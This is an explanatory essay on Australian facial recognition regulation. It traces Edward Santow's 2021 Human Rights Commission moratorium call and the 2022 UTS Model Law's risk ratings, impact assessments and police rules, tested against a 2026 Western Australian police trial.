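# Edward Santow on facial recognition: the 2021 moratorium call and the 2022 model law

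## The 2021 call for a moratorium on high-risk facial recognition

Facial recognition technology uses data drawn from a person's face to verify who they are, identify them, or infer something about them. In 2021 Australia had no statute written for it. Edward Santow, a human rights lawyer, was Australia's Human Rights Commissioner until the end of July that year. He led a three-year project on technology at the Australian Human Rights Commission, an independent statutory body that can recommend laws but cannot make them. In May 2021 the Commission called for a moratorium, or temporary legal ban, on high-risk uses of facial recognition. Santow then moved to the University of Technology Sydney. In September 2022 he and two colleagues at its Human Technology Institute, Nicholas Davis and Lauren Perry, published the outline of a statute for the technology, called the Model Law.

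### What the technology does and what the Privacy Act demands

Davis, Perry and Santow (2022), in *Facial Recognition Technology*, divide the technology into three functions. Facial verification is one-to-one matching, as when a phone compares the face in front of it with its owner's stored record to decide whether to unlock. Facial identification is one-to-many matching, which searches a database of faces to find out who someone is. A photo app can use it to sort a family's pictures by who appears in them, and police can use it to compare a suspect's picture with driver licence photos. Facial analysis infers traits such as age, emotion or intention from a face. Some software that monitors online exams uses it to flag students as suspicious. A camera that only detects a face in order to focus on it performs none of these functions and falls outside the Model Law.

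Verification makes a single comparison, usually with the person's cooperation. Identification may make millions, and each could produce a false match, which is why most of the concern in 2021 was about identification.

The Privacy Act 1988 does not mention facial recognition by name, but it already governs some uses of the technology. It treats biometric data as sensitive information, its most protected class, and an organisation generally needs a person's consent to collect it. The organisation must also take reasonable steps to notify people, and it faces limits on using the data for a new purpose. The Act does not cover small businesses, media organisations or political parties. Police bodies such as the Australian Federal Police may collect face data without consent where their functions reasonably require it, an exception that Davis and colleagues call broad.

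### The terms of the moratorium

The biometrics chapter of *Human Rights and Technology Final Report* (2021), by Farthing, Howell, Santow and colleagues, recommends a statute on facial recognition and other biometric technology (Recommendation 19), a moratorium until that statute is in force (Recommendation 20), and a right to sue over serious invasions of privacy (Recommendation 21).

The recommendation for a moratorium is a single sentence calling on the federal, state and territory governments to act, since all of them have police or other services that might use the technology and all share responsibility for regulating business. It does not distinguish between government agencies and companies, so the moratorium would bind anyone who uses the technology for the decisions it covers. iTnews' *Human Rights Commission calls for temporary ban on 'high-risk' govt facial recognition*, however,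 described a ban on government decision making. The moratorium would also cover fingerprint and gait systems.

It covers decisions with "a legal, or similarly significant, effect for individuals", a phrase from EU data protection law. A decision has a legal effect if it changes someone's legal status or rights, as an arrest does. It has a similarly significant effect if it influences their life or choices to a comparable degree. Refusing someone a home loan would be a fair example, but unlocking a phone has neither kind of effect.

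The recommendation also covers situations "where there is a high risk to human rights", and gives policing and law enforcement as the example. It has no closed list of high-risk uses. The Australian Human Rights Commission's media release, *Australians Deserve Technology that Protects Human Rights* (2021), names policing, social security and banking as high-risk areas for artificial intelligence generally. The chapter adds schools, and suggests judging new cases by the type of biometric technology, the decisions it will be used for, and the legal protections that already exist. By these criteria, one-to-many matching by police is far riskier than using the same software to take payments in a café.

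The words about high risk seem to set a second, wider trigger for the moratorium, but the commentary says it would "apply only to uses of such technology to make decisions" affecting legal or similarly significant rights. If a camera network records who walks past but nobody makes decisions about them, it falls outside the moratorium on the narrow reading and probably within it on the wide one.

The moratorium has no fixed end date and lapses when the statute in Recommendation 19 comes into effect. A token statute would not end it, because the recommendation requires a law that expressly protects human rights, covers the same class of decisions as the moratorium, and follows in-depth consultation with the community, industry and expert bodies. This gives a government that wants police to use facial recognition a reason to legislate quickly. Unfortunately, the same governments would first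 have to impose the moratorium on themselves, and one in no hurry to legislate could decline.

The right to sue would go beyond the Privacy Act, which protects information about people but does not let them bring a direct action for a breach. It would also cover deliberate, reckless or negligent intrusions on a person's body or private space by public or private organisations. The Australian Law Reform Commission had recommended a similar right in 2014. The right did not depend on the facial recognition statute and would have been useful against any kind of surveillance.

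### From the 2019 proposal to the 2021 recommendation

The Commission had first proposed a moratorium in December 2019, in a discussion paper that, according to Biometric Update's *Australian Commission calls for partial facial biometrics moratorium*, ran to 232 pages and contained 29 proposals. The 2019 version, as reported in iTnews' *Human Rights Commission wants moratorium on expanding facial recognition*, covered only facial recognition, applied only to decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect, and was to last until "an appropriate legal framework has been put in place". By 2021 the Commission had added other biometrics and a reference to high risk to human rights, and had tied the end of the moratorium to specific legislation. Participants at two of its roundtables had asked for a ban on more technologies.

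The Australian Human Rights Commission consulted for three years through a national survey, roundtables, meetings with experts and formal submissions. The consultation covered topics ranging from algorithmic bias to television captions, so its breadth is weak evidence of support for the moratorium in particular. Farthing and colleagues cite nine submissions in favour of a limited or partial ban, mostly from civil society, academic and legal bodies, and four against.

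### Two arguments that need different remedies

In a 2021 interview with the science magazine Cosmos, Santow separated two problems with facial identification. One is that the software makes mistakes, more often with people with dark skin, women and people with physical disabilities. In policing, these mistakes can be grave. Detroit police arrested a Black man, Robert Williams, after a facial recognition tool wrongly matched him with a suspect.

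Farthing and colleagues cite an independent review of 42 matches from police trials in London between 2018 and 2019. Human operators rejected 16 matches as not credible, and officers lost four people in the crowd. Of the 22 people they stopped, 14 were the wrong person. The sample is tiny and the software is now old, but the results show that even when a human checks the matches, most of the people police stop can be the wrong ones.

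Laboratory results look much better. According to Davis and colleagues, as of 2022 the best algorithms in US government tests had error rates as low as 0.1% on good photographs, but the same algorithms had error rates above 20% on poor ones. About a million travellers pass through Sydney Airport in a week, so even an error rate of 0.1% would mean 1,000 wrong results, and a rate of 1% would mean 10,000.

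In one comparison in the same report, people did worse than software. Commercial algorithms got about 3% of identifications wrong, academic models about twice that, and human assessors about twice as many again. Error rates alone therefore cannot justify a moratorium. Davis and colleagues reply that software repeats its errors at a scale no human could manage. It also matters who bears those errors. The UK's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, quoted by Farthing and colleagues, found that false matches depend partly on the make-up of the watchlist, the set of stored faces that a system checks passers-by against. This is true even if the algorithm itself is unbiased.

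Better software and stricter rules could address much of this. Santow told Cosmos that the law should bar a system from high-stakes decisions unless it is accurate enough and its errors are not concentrated in particular groups. He was harsher about emotion-recognition software, where the inference itself may be unsound. "We can slide into phrenology really quickly," he said in July 2021.

Santow also argued that even if every match were correct, people would lose the ability to move about in public without being watched. That same month, the Australian news site Crikey (2021) reported his warning at a Monash University webinar that Australia was "sliding into mass surveillance". He said Australians would be putting up with far more surveillance than they ever had before. He did not want the discussion to focus on China, because liberal democracies were adopting the technology too.

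Santow's example was the federal Identity-matching Services Bill 2019, which would have used state driver licence photographs to build a national database for facial recognition. The government justified the bill as a way to catch terrorists and the worst criminals, but Santow said it would have made much wider uses possible. Farthing and colleagues similarly fear that Australians might give up their privacy a little at a time, "in ways that cannot be undone". They add that the prospect of police scrutiny can keep people away from lawful protests.

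This second argument seems stronger over the long run, since accuracy keeps improving and that makes surveillance easier. But the moratorium addresses it less well, because a ban that applies only to significant decisions about individuals is better suited to preventing wrongful arrests. The harm from mass surveillance accumulates, and most people on camera are never the subject of a decision, so only the wide reading of Recommendation 20 covers them.

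### Objections from both sides

Industry's main complaint was that a ban would block useful applications along with harmful ones. Herbert Smith Freehills' *Controversies over biometric data use risk obscuring the huge benefits* (2020) called for a rethink of such "default", short-term and reactive responses. The law firm, one of the Commission's partners on the project, also opposed the moratorium in a formal submission, as did Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and the Commonwealth Bank. These four argued that even a limited ban could cause uncertainty and slow adoption, disadvantaging Australian citizens and industry. The accounting firm KPMG acknowledged the risks but doubted that a limited moratorium would have the desired effect when the technology was already in use.

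The Commission replied that the moratorium "would not apply to all uses". This answers the objection for phones, passport gates and apps that help blind people recognise who is in the room, but it is less convincing for police work. Policing is the only field the moratorium names, and the benefits that Farthing and colleagues themselves list include finding missing persons and prosecuting child exploitation. The recommendation contains no exception for such cases. The US state of Vermont included a narrow exception for child sexual abuse investigations in its ban on police use. An Australian parliament could have added a similar exception, but the critics had a point about the recommendation as written.

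Others thought a moratorium was too weak. An open letter published by the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch accepts that a pause would allow time for evidence and debate, but argues it is already clear that biometric recognition in publicly accessible spaces is incompatible with human rights and that governments should ban it permanently. This will appeal to anyone who gives most weight to Santow's second argument, because if the harm lies in constant watching, no accuracy standard will remove it. The Commission's position depends on some uses in public being justifiable under proper safeguards, which the signatories deny.

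### The "blunt instrument" of 2022

Sixteen months after the Commission's report came out, Santow was describing moratoriums in language close to his critics'. Discussing San Francisco's 2019 restrictions on police use, Davis and colleagues, including Santow, call this sort of moratorium "a limited and blunt instrument". They argue that a narrow ban leaves many uses unregulated, while a ban on all development and use, which no major jurisdiction had tried, would stop applications with clear public benefit.

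In an article for The Conversation that September, the three authors weighed the options for Australia. They argued that doing nothing would leave people unprotected and keep the country on its path towards mass surveillance. It would also reward less scrupulous companies, which had gained market share after Meta, Amazon and Microsoft cut back their facial recognition services, partly because effective regulation was lacking. The article's example was Clearview AI, an American company that took billions of face images from websites without consent and sold a matching service to police. In 2021 Australia's privacy regulator found that both Clearview and the Australian Federal Police had broken privacy law, but the authors noted that such enforcement is rare.

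They were also critical of bans, writing that existing ones had many exceptions and were "at best a temporary solution". They preferred a statute that regulates each use according to its risk, encourages uses with clear public benefit and, with some exceptions, prohibits the most dangerous ones.

The market argument is a good argument against inaction, but it does not favour a statute over a moratorium, since either would bind Clearview as much as Microsoft. Their two objections to bans only partly apply to Santow's 2021 proposal, which was much wider than San Francisco's rule but much narrower than a total prohibition. A stronger objection to a moratorium on its own is that it sets no rules for the uses it permits and provides no way to tell a justified high-risk use from an unjustified one.

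Santow's goal did not change between the 2021 moratorium call and the 2022 model law. The moratorium was designed to be temporary, lasting only until legislation was in place, and the Commission had already said that the legislation should prohibit some uses outright. Writing the law that Recommendation 19 had asked for was an obvious next step for Santow, who had just spent three years asking for it. Soon after he joined the university, Monash Lens' *How should we regulate the use of facial recognition in Australia?* reported that he was developing model legislation. Davis and colleagues also name the Commission's report among the influences on their own.

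Davis and colleagues ask the federal Attorney-General to introduce a bill, assign and fund a regulator, harmonise the law with the states and territories, and set up a taskforce. They do not ask for an interim ban, although the reasons for wanting one in 2021 still held and high-risk uses could continue while Parliament deliberated. They do not explain the omission. It may have been partly political, as both the Technology Council of Australia and the consumer group CHOICE supported the Model Law, and the Technology Council would have been harder to persuade to support a ban. The university also acknowledges a donation to its programme on responsible technology from Microsoft, which opposed the moratorium, though no evidence connects the donation with the omission.

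A simpler explanation is that nobody in government had taken up the idea. According to Biometric Update, the government had still not responded to the Commission's report by March 2023, and the proposed pause was protecting no one because no government would impose it.

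## How the model law rates the risk of a facial recognition system

The Model Law grades uses of facial recognition by risk, whereas the 2021 moratorium would have either banned a use or left it alone. Developers, who make or sell a facial recognition product, and deployers, who use it on people, make the first assessment. They consider five factors: where the system is used, its function, its performance, its role in decisions, and whether people can consent. They give each factor a vulnerability rating of moderate, significant or extreme. Together, the ratings determine whether the use as a whole is base-level, elevated or high risk. Legal duties grow with the risk level, and the Model Law generally prohibits high-risk uses.

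The risk level belongs to a particular use, so the same software can be base-level in one building and high-risk in another.

### How the authors arrived at the scale

In February 2022 Davis, Perry and Santow invited 11 experts to advise them, including a director from the New South Wales police, a Home Affairs official, a Microsoft policy director and a lawyer from the Human Rights Law Centre. The group held three formal meetings, but the authors did not ask it to endorse the report, so its members may not have agreed on the ratings. The university funded the work.

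The authors also commissioned six online focus groups with 42 people, divided by age and by whether they called themselves keen or reluctant users of technology. Participants tried a simulation in which they used their faces to enter a secure building, confirm their identity for a home loan and pass an airport check. In the fourth scenario, police software judged from their faces how aggressive they were. Afterwards, participants recognised that verification was convenient where a mistake would be easy to fix, and they were particularly worried about facial analysis.

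Many participants wanted the law to require notice and consent, and to let organisations use face data only for the purpose they collected it for. They also wanted proof of accuracy before wider use, and did not want decisions in riskier settings to be based on facial recognition alone. The five factors include consent, accuracy and decisions.

The focus groups are weak evidence for the scale. Forty-two people are too few to represent Australia, and the Human Technology Institute had designed the scenarios to run from lower to higher risk, so the last one unsurprisingly worried people most. According to Davis and colleagues, most participants thought about risks to themselves, such as a data breach, rather than mass surveillance. The groups therefore lend little support to the scale's strictest rating for place, which applies to streets and shops.

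### Place and function

Davis and colleagues set minimum ratings for most of the factors. A deployer can go higher if the circumstances are worse than usual.

| Factor | Moderate | Significant | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Workplaces, schools, homes, cars, online spaces | Stadiums, pubs, theatres | Streets, parks, libraries, shops |
| Function | Facial verification | Facial identification | Facial analysis |
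| Performance | No fixed minimum | No fixed minimum | No fixed minimum |
| Role in decisions | No fixed minimum | Decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect | Possible if automation adds to the risk |
| Consent | Everyone can give or refuse it | Some people cannot | A large proportion cannot |

The ratings for place depend on how freely people can come and go. Nobody has to show identification in a street or supermarket, and Davis and colleagues argue that this relative anonymity lets people take part in public life without constant surveillance. A home is normally rated moderate because its occupants control what happens there. A visiting carer or someone living with an abusive partner has less control, so Davis and colleagues ask deployers to consider how a system might be misused against people with less power in the home.

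The Model Law rates the place where a system is used as a separate factor, which closes a gap in the moratorium. Under a narrow reading, the 2021 recommendation did not cover a camera network that only records passers-by. The Model Law rates such a network as extreme risk because of its location alone. This addresses Santow's argument about mass surveillance much better than a rule about decisions could.

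But the factor is also too broad. The report gives public transport as an example of an open space, so on a literal reading, someone who unlocks a phone with their face on a train is using facial recognition in an extreme location. The authors plainly do not want to ban this, so they need another part of the scheme to allow it.

Verification is rated lower than identification and analysis because it can do little more than confirm a claimed identity, while the other two have many more uses and affect more rights. If a system combines functions, the riskiest one determines the rating. The ratings don't depend on the size of the database. Searching 20 employees and searching every licensed driver in the country are both rated "significant", although a larger database creates more opportunities for a false match.

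### Performance

Developers and deployers must consider a system's accuracy, reliability and security, but the model law sets no minimum level of performance. They cannot rely on laboratory tests alone, and must also consider the conditions of actual use, staff training, the quality of the stored photos, and whether errors affect some groups more than others.

The Sydney Airport calculation, which gives 10,000 wrong results at a 1% error rate, doesn't distinguish false matches from misses. A false match links a face to the wrong person, while a miss fails to link two photos of the same person. Operators choose how similar two faces must be for the system to declare a match, and a stricter cutoff produces fewer false matches but more misses. If an airport is searching for a few hundred wanted people, nearly every traveller could be falsely matched, but only the wanted people could be missed.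 The 10,000 wrong results would all involve innocent travellers only if the 1% were the false match rate.

The best algorithms' 0.1% error rate on good photos in 2022 was far from typical. Davis and colleagues also cited US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests of 293 identification algorithms, whose miss rates ranged from a few tenths of one per cent to more than 50%.

The best systems have improved since then. *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) reports that by early 2025, the best system in a NIST search of 1.6 million mugshots missed about one true match in 2,000 (0.05%). It wrongly named someone in about one search in 300. Even at that rate, scanning a million travellers would produce more than 3,000 false alarms, although an airport's watchlist would be much shorter and should produce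 fewer. *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark* (Biometric Update, 2025) reported that the lowest error rate with 12 million mugshots was 0.07%.

Many products are less accurate than the leading ones. In March 2026, Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* described a verification algorithm that ranked 112th of more than 350 on border photos. It missed 1.08% of true matches when its cutoff was set to allow one false match in a million.

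Results are also much worse with poorer photos. The Federation of American Scientists cites a leading system whose misses rose about eighteenfold, to roughly one in 30, when it matched kiosk photos against visa photos. Surveillance footage is harder still. Christopher Gatlin, an American, spent 17 months in jail after software matched him to a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face. Laboratory scores for good photos would not have revealed that risk. The 2022 figures for good photos are out of date, but the warning about poor photos still applies.

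Error rates still differ between demographic groups. In the same NIST tests, as of March 2025, the top-performing algorithm falsely matched West African women over 65 in about one in 50 comparisons, and Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 in about one in 15,000. Comparisons between such narrow groups are noisy, and mislabelled photos may inflate the differences. But across the ten best systems, false matches were about 23 times as common for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans, and 4.6 times as common for women as for men. The chief scientist of a leading face recognition company told the Federation's researchers that in practice the gap between racial groups was only about 1.5 times.

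NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that poor lighting and badly aimed cameras can cause misses, but that false matches differ between groups even when the photos are pristine, so better cameras would not remove that difference. The gap can grow in a one-to-many search if the affected group appears both in the database and among the people the system searches for. A deployer who quoted only a product's average accuracy would therefore leave out much of what the performance factor covers.

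### Decisions and consent

A deployer rates a system's role in decisions by first asking whether its output contributes materially to a decision about someone. If it does, and the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect, the rating is at least "significant". The rating rises if the decision is partly or wholly automated. Using facial recognition to decide whether someone can receive welfare has a legal effect. Wrongly turning a customer away because of a store's list of banned people probably has a similarly significant effect, even though nobody has an unconditional right to enter a shop.

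Davis and colleagues worry that automation removes discretion, makes decisions hard to explain and spreads mistakes quickly, though they do not regard it as wrong in itself. A correction may also come too late for someone who has already gone without welfare. They treat a person with the power to override the system as a safeguard, provided the review is meaningful. This may be optimistic. The Federation of American Scientists points out that the software is often more accurate than people and tends to fail on difficult cases, which human checkers are least able to correct.

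The model law rates the risk related to consent as moderate when everyone has a real choice, as when a bank offers face login as an alternative to a password. The risk is significant when some people have no real choice, as when a supermarket scans every customer and relies on a sign at the entrance. It is extreme for covert cameras on a street, government services with no alternative, and systems in schools with children under 13.

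Under the Model Law, consent alone does not make a use lawful. Prisoners, people in immigration detention and some people in care homes may be unable to refuse freely, and agreeing to a loss of privacy does not generally justify restrictions on other rights. The privacy regulator had warned that asking for consent too often leads to "consent fatigue", in which people agree without thinking. Davis and colleagues want a presumption against using the technology where children have little choice about it.

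### Combining the ratings

The highest of the five vulnerability ratings presumptively sets the risk level. If all five are moderate, the use is base-level. One significant rating makes it elevated, and one extreme rating makes it high, even if the other four are moderate.

The model law does not add the ratings together, so a use with four significant ratings gets the same presumptive level as a use with one. The rule is crude, but it stops a company from offsetting a serious problem with good ratings on other factors, so a system that covertly scans a street is high-risk even if it is accurate.

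In an example invented for this section, an office installs a camera at its staff entrance. Employees type in a staff number, and the system compares their face with the one photo stored under that number. Anyone who prefers can use a swipe card. The location rating is moderate because a workplace is a closed space, and the function rating is moderate because the system only verifies identity. A mistake delays someone for the few seconds it takes to find their card, and the card gives them a real choice. If the system also works well for all staff, all five ratings are moderate and the system is base-level risk.

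The office then stops using staff numbers, and the camera searches the whole staff database to find out who is at the door. This is identification, which is rated significant, so the door's risk level becomes elevated. The camera may also scan couriers and visitors who never agreed to it, which would make the rating for consent significant too, but the risk level would stay the same. Finally, the employer keeps the same camera but adds software that infers whether staff look tired or angry. Facial analysis is rated extreme, so the door is now presumptively high-risk, even if the inferred mood never affects who gets in.

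A company can rebut the presumption by citing the particular circumstances and the likely effect of its safeguards. This is presumably how unlocking a phone on a train avoids a high rating. Davis and colleagues do not say how strong the evidence must be. The test is also somewhat circular, because the risk level is supposed to determine which safeguards a company needs, yet the company can cite those safeguards to argue for a lower level.

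### Whether the limit on rights is justified

The risk level indicates how badly a use might affect people's rights. The Model Law uses a separate test, taken from international human rights law, to determine whether that effect is justified. The company must identify the rights affected, which will almost always include privacy. Privacy can be limited, unlike absolute rights such as freedom from torture, but any limit must serve a legitimate aim and be reasonable, necessary and proportionate to that aim.

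Davis and colleagues illustrate this with a school that wants to mark the roll by facial recognition. Knowing where pupils are is a legitimate aim, since it helps keep them safe. But a teacher can call out their names without collecting anyone's biometric data, so the system could well fail the test.

Applied strictly, this reasoning would also rule out facial recognition at the office door, because a swipe card would work too. The best reply is probably that employees who choose the camera, unlike the pupils, have agreed to a small loss of privacy for their own convenience. The school example therefore depends on consent as well as on whether there is an alternative. The school's system would already be presumed high-risk if it were used on children under 13, so the test matters more for older pupils, where the consent rating might be lower.

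### The impact assessment and the public register

The ratings go into a Facial Recognition Impact Assessment, which a company must complete before using the system on people. In the first step, the company declares the intended uses, who they will affect, the five factors and the overall risk level. It also declares that it has considered whether any limit on rights is justified, and that it reasonably believes the system complies with Australian law.

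In the second step, risk management, the company lists the problems it found, the system's technical limits and what it has done about them. It must include test results showing any performance gaps between demographic groups, and state the conditions under which its rating remains valid. Organisations do not always run such checks voluntarily. In 2020 the Court of Appeal of England and Wales found that South Wales Police, who were comparing live camera images with a watchlist, had never satisfied themselves that the software was free of unacceptable racial or sex bias.

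Developers must complete both steps for every product they offer in Australia. The rules for deployers are lighter at the base level. A private person using a base-level product for non-commercial purposes, within the conditions of an assessment already on the register, does not have to do anything. An organisation in the same position only has to register that it is relying on the existing assessment. A deployer must complete both steps if the risk is elevated, if it wants to go beyond the registered conditions, or if no earlier assessment exists. (The template at the back of the report appears to excuse base-level deployers from the second step even in this last case, which a bill would need to clear up.)

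In the office example, the employer could rely on the vendor's assessment while the door system was used only to verify staff. Once the system was used to search the database, the employer would have to complete its own assessment. Any change to a system's design, purpose or context that affects the five factors requires a review of the assessment.

The regulator would publish the assessments in a searchable online register, and companies would also have to make their own available for free. An entry would not mean the regulator had approved the system. In February 2023, according to the Human Technology Institute, the Attorney-General's review of the Privacy Act endorsed a risk assessment approach in principle.

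### Letting companies rate themselves

The scheme's main weakness is that companies rate their own systems. A high rating generally means a ban, so a company has a reason to choose an elevated rating instead. When the report came out, Davis complained that the companies still selling facial recognition were "not required to focus on the basic rights" of the people affected. Under the Model Law, those companies would write the first assessments, and their base-level customers could adopt them.

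The University of Technology Sydney emphasised at the launch that the public and the regulator could challenge an assessment. The regulator could audit an assessment on its own initiative and replace the company's rating. Affected people, or groups supporting them, could complain that an assessment was wrong or that a use broke the law. Either side could then ask a court to review the regulator's decision for legal error.

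Most of these powers would apply only after a system was already running. Davis and colleagues expect so many assessments that it would be "unreasonably costly" for the regulator to check each one. Enforcement like the action against Clearview AI was already rare. Complaints also depend on people knowing about a system. The register would help them question a company that had understated its system's risk, but not one that had never registered.

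The minimum ratings make self-rating less permissive because they cover the facts that outsiders can check most easily. A supermarket could not plausibly claim to be a closed space, for example, and a consumer group could quickly spot such a claim in the register. The greater danger is that a company admits its location carries extreme risk but argues that its safeguards reduce the overall risk to elevated. It could act on that argument until someone successfully challenged it.

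A bill could fix this by letting companies rate their own systems only if they follow the presumption. Any lower rating would need the regulator's approval. The regulator would then have far fewer assessments to check, and it could deal with harmless uses such as phone unlocking as a group, through the illustrative risk assessments that Davis and colleagues already want it to publish.

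## What the model law requires, forbids and permits

The Model Law imposes base-level duties on every use of facial recognition and additional duties on elevated-risk uses. It prohibits high-risk uses unless one of three exceptions applies, and even then the user must meet the duties from the lower levels.

### Base-level and elevated uses

Apart from the impact assessment, the main base-level duty is to comply with the Privacy Act without using its exemptions. A small business that lets customers log in to its online shop with their faces can currently claim the small business exemption. Under the Model Law, that business, political parties and media organisations would all have the same privacy duties as a bank. Davis and colleagues would also treat all data drawn from a face as sensitive information, including data outside the Privacy Act's definition of biometric data. This would help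 with facial analysis, which can estimate a shopper's mood without identifying anyone.

Deployers must tell people, at the time and place of use, that they are using facial recognition and why, and must give them a way to opt out. Consent must be a "clear affirmative act", so walking past a sign would not be enough. Anyone who refuses must be able to get the same goods, service or entry another way on substantially similar terms, unless facial recognition is the only practical way to decide who gets access.

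These consent rules are hard to reconcile with the risk ratings. If a stadium scans every face at the gate, some spectators cannot refuse, which is a reason to rate the use as elevated risk. But the base-level duties also apply to elevated-risk uses, and they require that everyone be able to refuse. Read strictly, the consent duty would prohibit many uses that the elevated level appears to allow, so a bill would have to state which rule takes precedence. Davis and colleagues waive consent only in rare circumstances, such as police work where asking would compromise an investigation.

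The last base-level duty is to comply with a technical standard covering matters such as security, audit logs, image quality and testing across demographic groups. The summary of the 2022 report says this standard would have "the force of law". The chapter on legal duties says it would add no requirements beyond those in the Model Law and other statutes, and would "simply assist with compliance". These descriptions are consistent if the standard only fills in detail, for example by listing the steps that count as reasonable for keeping data accurate. But the same chapter says the standard should require deployers to keep detailed audit logs, which no other base-level rule mentions.

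The chapter compares the standard with those made under the Disability Discrimination Act, which are unlawful to breach. This suggests that the standard would be binding. A company that kept no logs would need to know whether it had broken the law or only ignored advice. A binding standard also fits better with the main reason given for having one, which is that a minister or agency can update it faster than Parliament can amend an Act.

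For an elevated use, developers or deployers must also offer human review when facial recognition materially contributes to a decision with a legal or similarly significant effect. They must train the staff who run the system. The regulator or a court can demand a report on the system's performance, security breaches, requests to correct data and departures from normal procedure.

Deployers of elevated systems also owe a duty of care to the people they use the system on, who can sue for a breach. This is probably the most valuable of the elevated duties, because the Privacy Act gave people no such right in 2022. The duty is oddly worded as a duty of care to deploy the system "lawfully", which sounds more like a right to sue for breaking the statute than like ordinary negligence.

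### High-risk uses and the two tests for authorising them

The ban on high-risk uses has exceptions for academic research, for police and security agencies, and for anyone who obtains the regulator's authorisation.

The research exception is narrow. A regulated body such as a public university must supervise the project, which will normally need approval from an ethics committee. Researchers must still register an impact assessment, and the system must not produce decisions that have a legal or similarly significant effect on anyone.

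The regulator's power to authorise other uses is much wider. Davis and colleagues have in mind products such as a phone app that reads facial expressions for a blind user. The app is presumptively high-risk because it uses facial analysis, but it has an obvious benefit. The regulator could attach conditions, charge applicants for the cost of the process, and delegate certification to qualified outside bodies. Companies that want to catch shoplifters cannot use the police exception, but they can apply for authorisation.

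The report words the test for granting an application in two ways. In one passage, the regulator must be satisfied that the use is justified under international human rights law, while in the next, the applicant must show that the risks to human rights "can be addressed or managed appropriately".

These tests can give different answers. The school that wants to mark the roll by facial recognition could plausibly claim to have managed the risks if its system were accurate, well secured and deleted its data every day. It would still struggle to show that the system was necessary, because a teacher can call out names. The stricter test seems better for a bill, since the impact assessment already deals with managing risks. The app for blind users should pass both tests.

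### The rules for police

Police would get an exception with many conditions. Most importantly, the regulator would have to review and authorise their impact assessment before police used any facial recognition system. The regulator would also have to be satisfied that the system performs close to the best in the world. Companies, by contrast, would rate themselves and might be challenged later.

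Police could use high-risk systems only to investigate serious crimes, to identify the dead for a coroner, and in limited missing persons cases. The report's example of a serious crime is one with "a minimum custodial sentence of three years or more". Taken literally, this would exclude nearly every offence, because Australian offences usually have a maximum sentence but no mandatory minimum. The intended threshold was presumably a maximum sentence of at least three years. The report acknowledges that sentences are an imperfect guide to seriousness and suggests the Australian Bureau of Statistics' index of offences as an alternative.

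Under the model law, a match could never be the sole proof of someone's identity in a criminal investigation or trial, and prosecutors would have to disclose any use of the technology to the court and the defendant. Police could not use fully automated identification. A second officer, generally more senior, would have to review a match before anyone acted on it. Police also could not use facial recognition to find whistleblowers or journalists' sources, or use facial analysis without specific authorisation.

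Live scanning of the public would require a face warrant. Police would apply to a judge or a similar independent authority, who could permit the scanning for a limited time and a specific purpose. The same rule would cover routine use that amounts to live scanning, such as officers photographing everyone at a protest and running the pictures through a database on the spot. Police would not need a face warrant to search footage they had lawfully obtained after a crime. Councils and private owners could not connect public CCTV networks to facial recognition at all.

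Davis and colleagues say little about how a judge should decide whether to issue a warrant. A warrant must have a purpose and an end date, but they do not say how strong the evidence must be that a wanted person will turn up, or how many bystanders police may scan to find that person.

### The Western Australian trial

Western Australia has since provided a good test case for the model law. From 22 June to 31 October 2026, state police parked marked vans in public places and compared passing faces with a watchlist, which they call an alert list. They scanned 1,380,882 faces in 100 deployments, according to Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology*. The system produced 292 alerts, nine of them incorrect, and police made 122 arrests.

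Police give the error rate as 0.00065%, which is nine false alerts divided by all the faces scanned. This is roughly the chance that an ordinary passer-by set off a false alert. The nine errors were about 3% of all alerts, a more useful figure for an officer deciding whether to trust an alert. Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial Scanned 1.38 Million Faces* (2026) reported that Civil Liberties Australia disputes the police calculation. Police commissioner Col Blanch said none of the nine people was arrested or complained, although each interacted with officers.

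Either figure is far better than the results of the London trials of 2018 and 2019, in which most of the people police stopped were the wrong ones. But the headline results do not include the wanted people who walked past undetected.

Under the Model Law the trial would have been high-risk, because it took place in the street and people could opt out only by avoiding the area. It would have met several of the police conditions. Officers checked every alert, an alert alone was not grounds for arrest, and police published their results. NIST and Britain's National Physical Laboratory had both tested the algorithm, which came from the Japanese company NEC. There were signs about the cameras, and the system deleted the data of anyone who was not on the list.

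The trial would not have met the Model Law's approval requirements. A superintendent or higher-ranking officer authorised each deployment after considering whether it was necessary and proportionate. These are sensible questions, but the Model Law would have required a judge to answer them. The regulator would also have had to approve the impact assessment first. The Office of the Information Commissioner WA (2026), the state's privacy watchdog, welcomed the work police had done on privacy risks, but said police had not invited it to take part in any formal consultation and that it had no input into the trial's design.

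Police assessed those risks themselves. Western Australia Police Force's *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2025) concluded that, with safeguards in place, the remaining risk was low in every privacy category. A companion assessment of the AI found a moderate remaining risk for transparency, partly because of limited community engagement. Police answered no to the form's question about whether the project would "primarily or especially affect Aboriginal people". Burt (2026) reported in *Western Australia Police criticized for cutting corners on LFR consultation, PIA* that Aboriginal advocates considered the consultation rushed and inadequate. A regulator with the power to withhold approval could have asked police for evidence before they deployed the vans.

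The alert list was also too broad for the Model Law. The Greek Herald's *Zempilas backs WA facial recognition trial* reports that it held more than 4,000 people, including suspects in serious offences but also people with outstanding warrants, some of which may have been for minor matters, and people banned from certain areas. Officers also identified and spoke to 146 registered sex offenders, about half the number of correct alerts. Checking on a registered offender is not the same as investigating a serious crime, and the Model Law as currently worded would not allow high-risk facial recognition for it, though many people will think such checks are a good use of police time.

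The trial also shows a practical problem with the Model Law. An officer has perhaps a minute to act on a live alert before the person disappears into the crowd, so a second, more senior officer would have to be present at every deployment. Police could manage this with one van, but would find it much harder with fifty.

### Critics who want a ban and critics who want fewer rules

The strongest objection to the face warrant is that it regulates mass scanning when it should prevent it. Western Australian police scanned nearly 5,000 faces for every correct alert, and a warrant would not have changed that. The signatories of the AlgorithmWatch letter would ban such scanning outright. Electronic Frontiers Australia's *WA police facial recognition* called real-time matching in public the "cherry sitting on top of the surveillance state cake". Davis and colleagues answer that some police uses have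 real value, such as identifying suspects and disaster victims, and that the warrant and the ban on connected CCTV would prevent permanent surveillance. Their answer is persuasive about permanent networks but less so about vans, because the report sets no limit on how many warrants a judge can grant.

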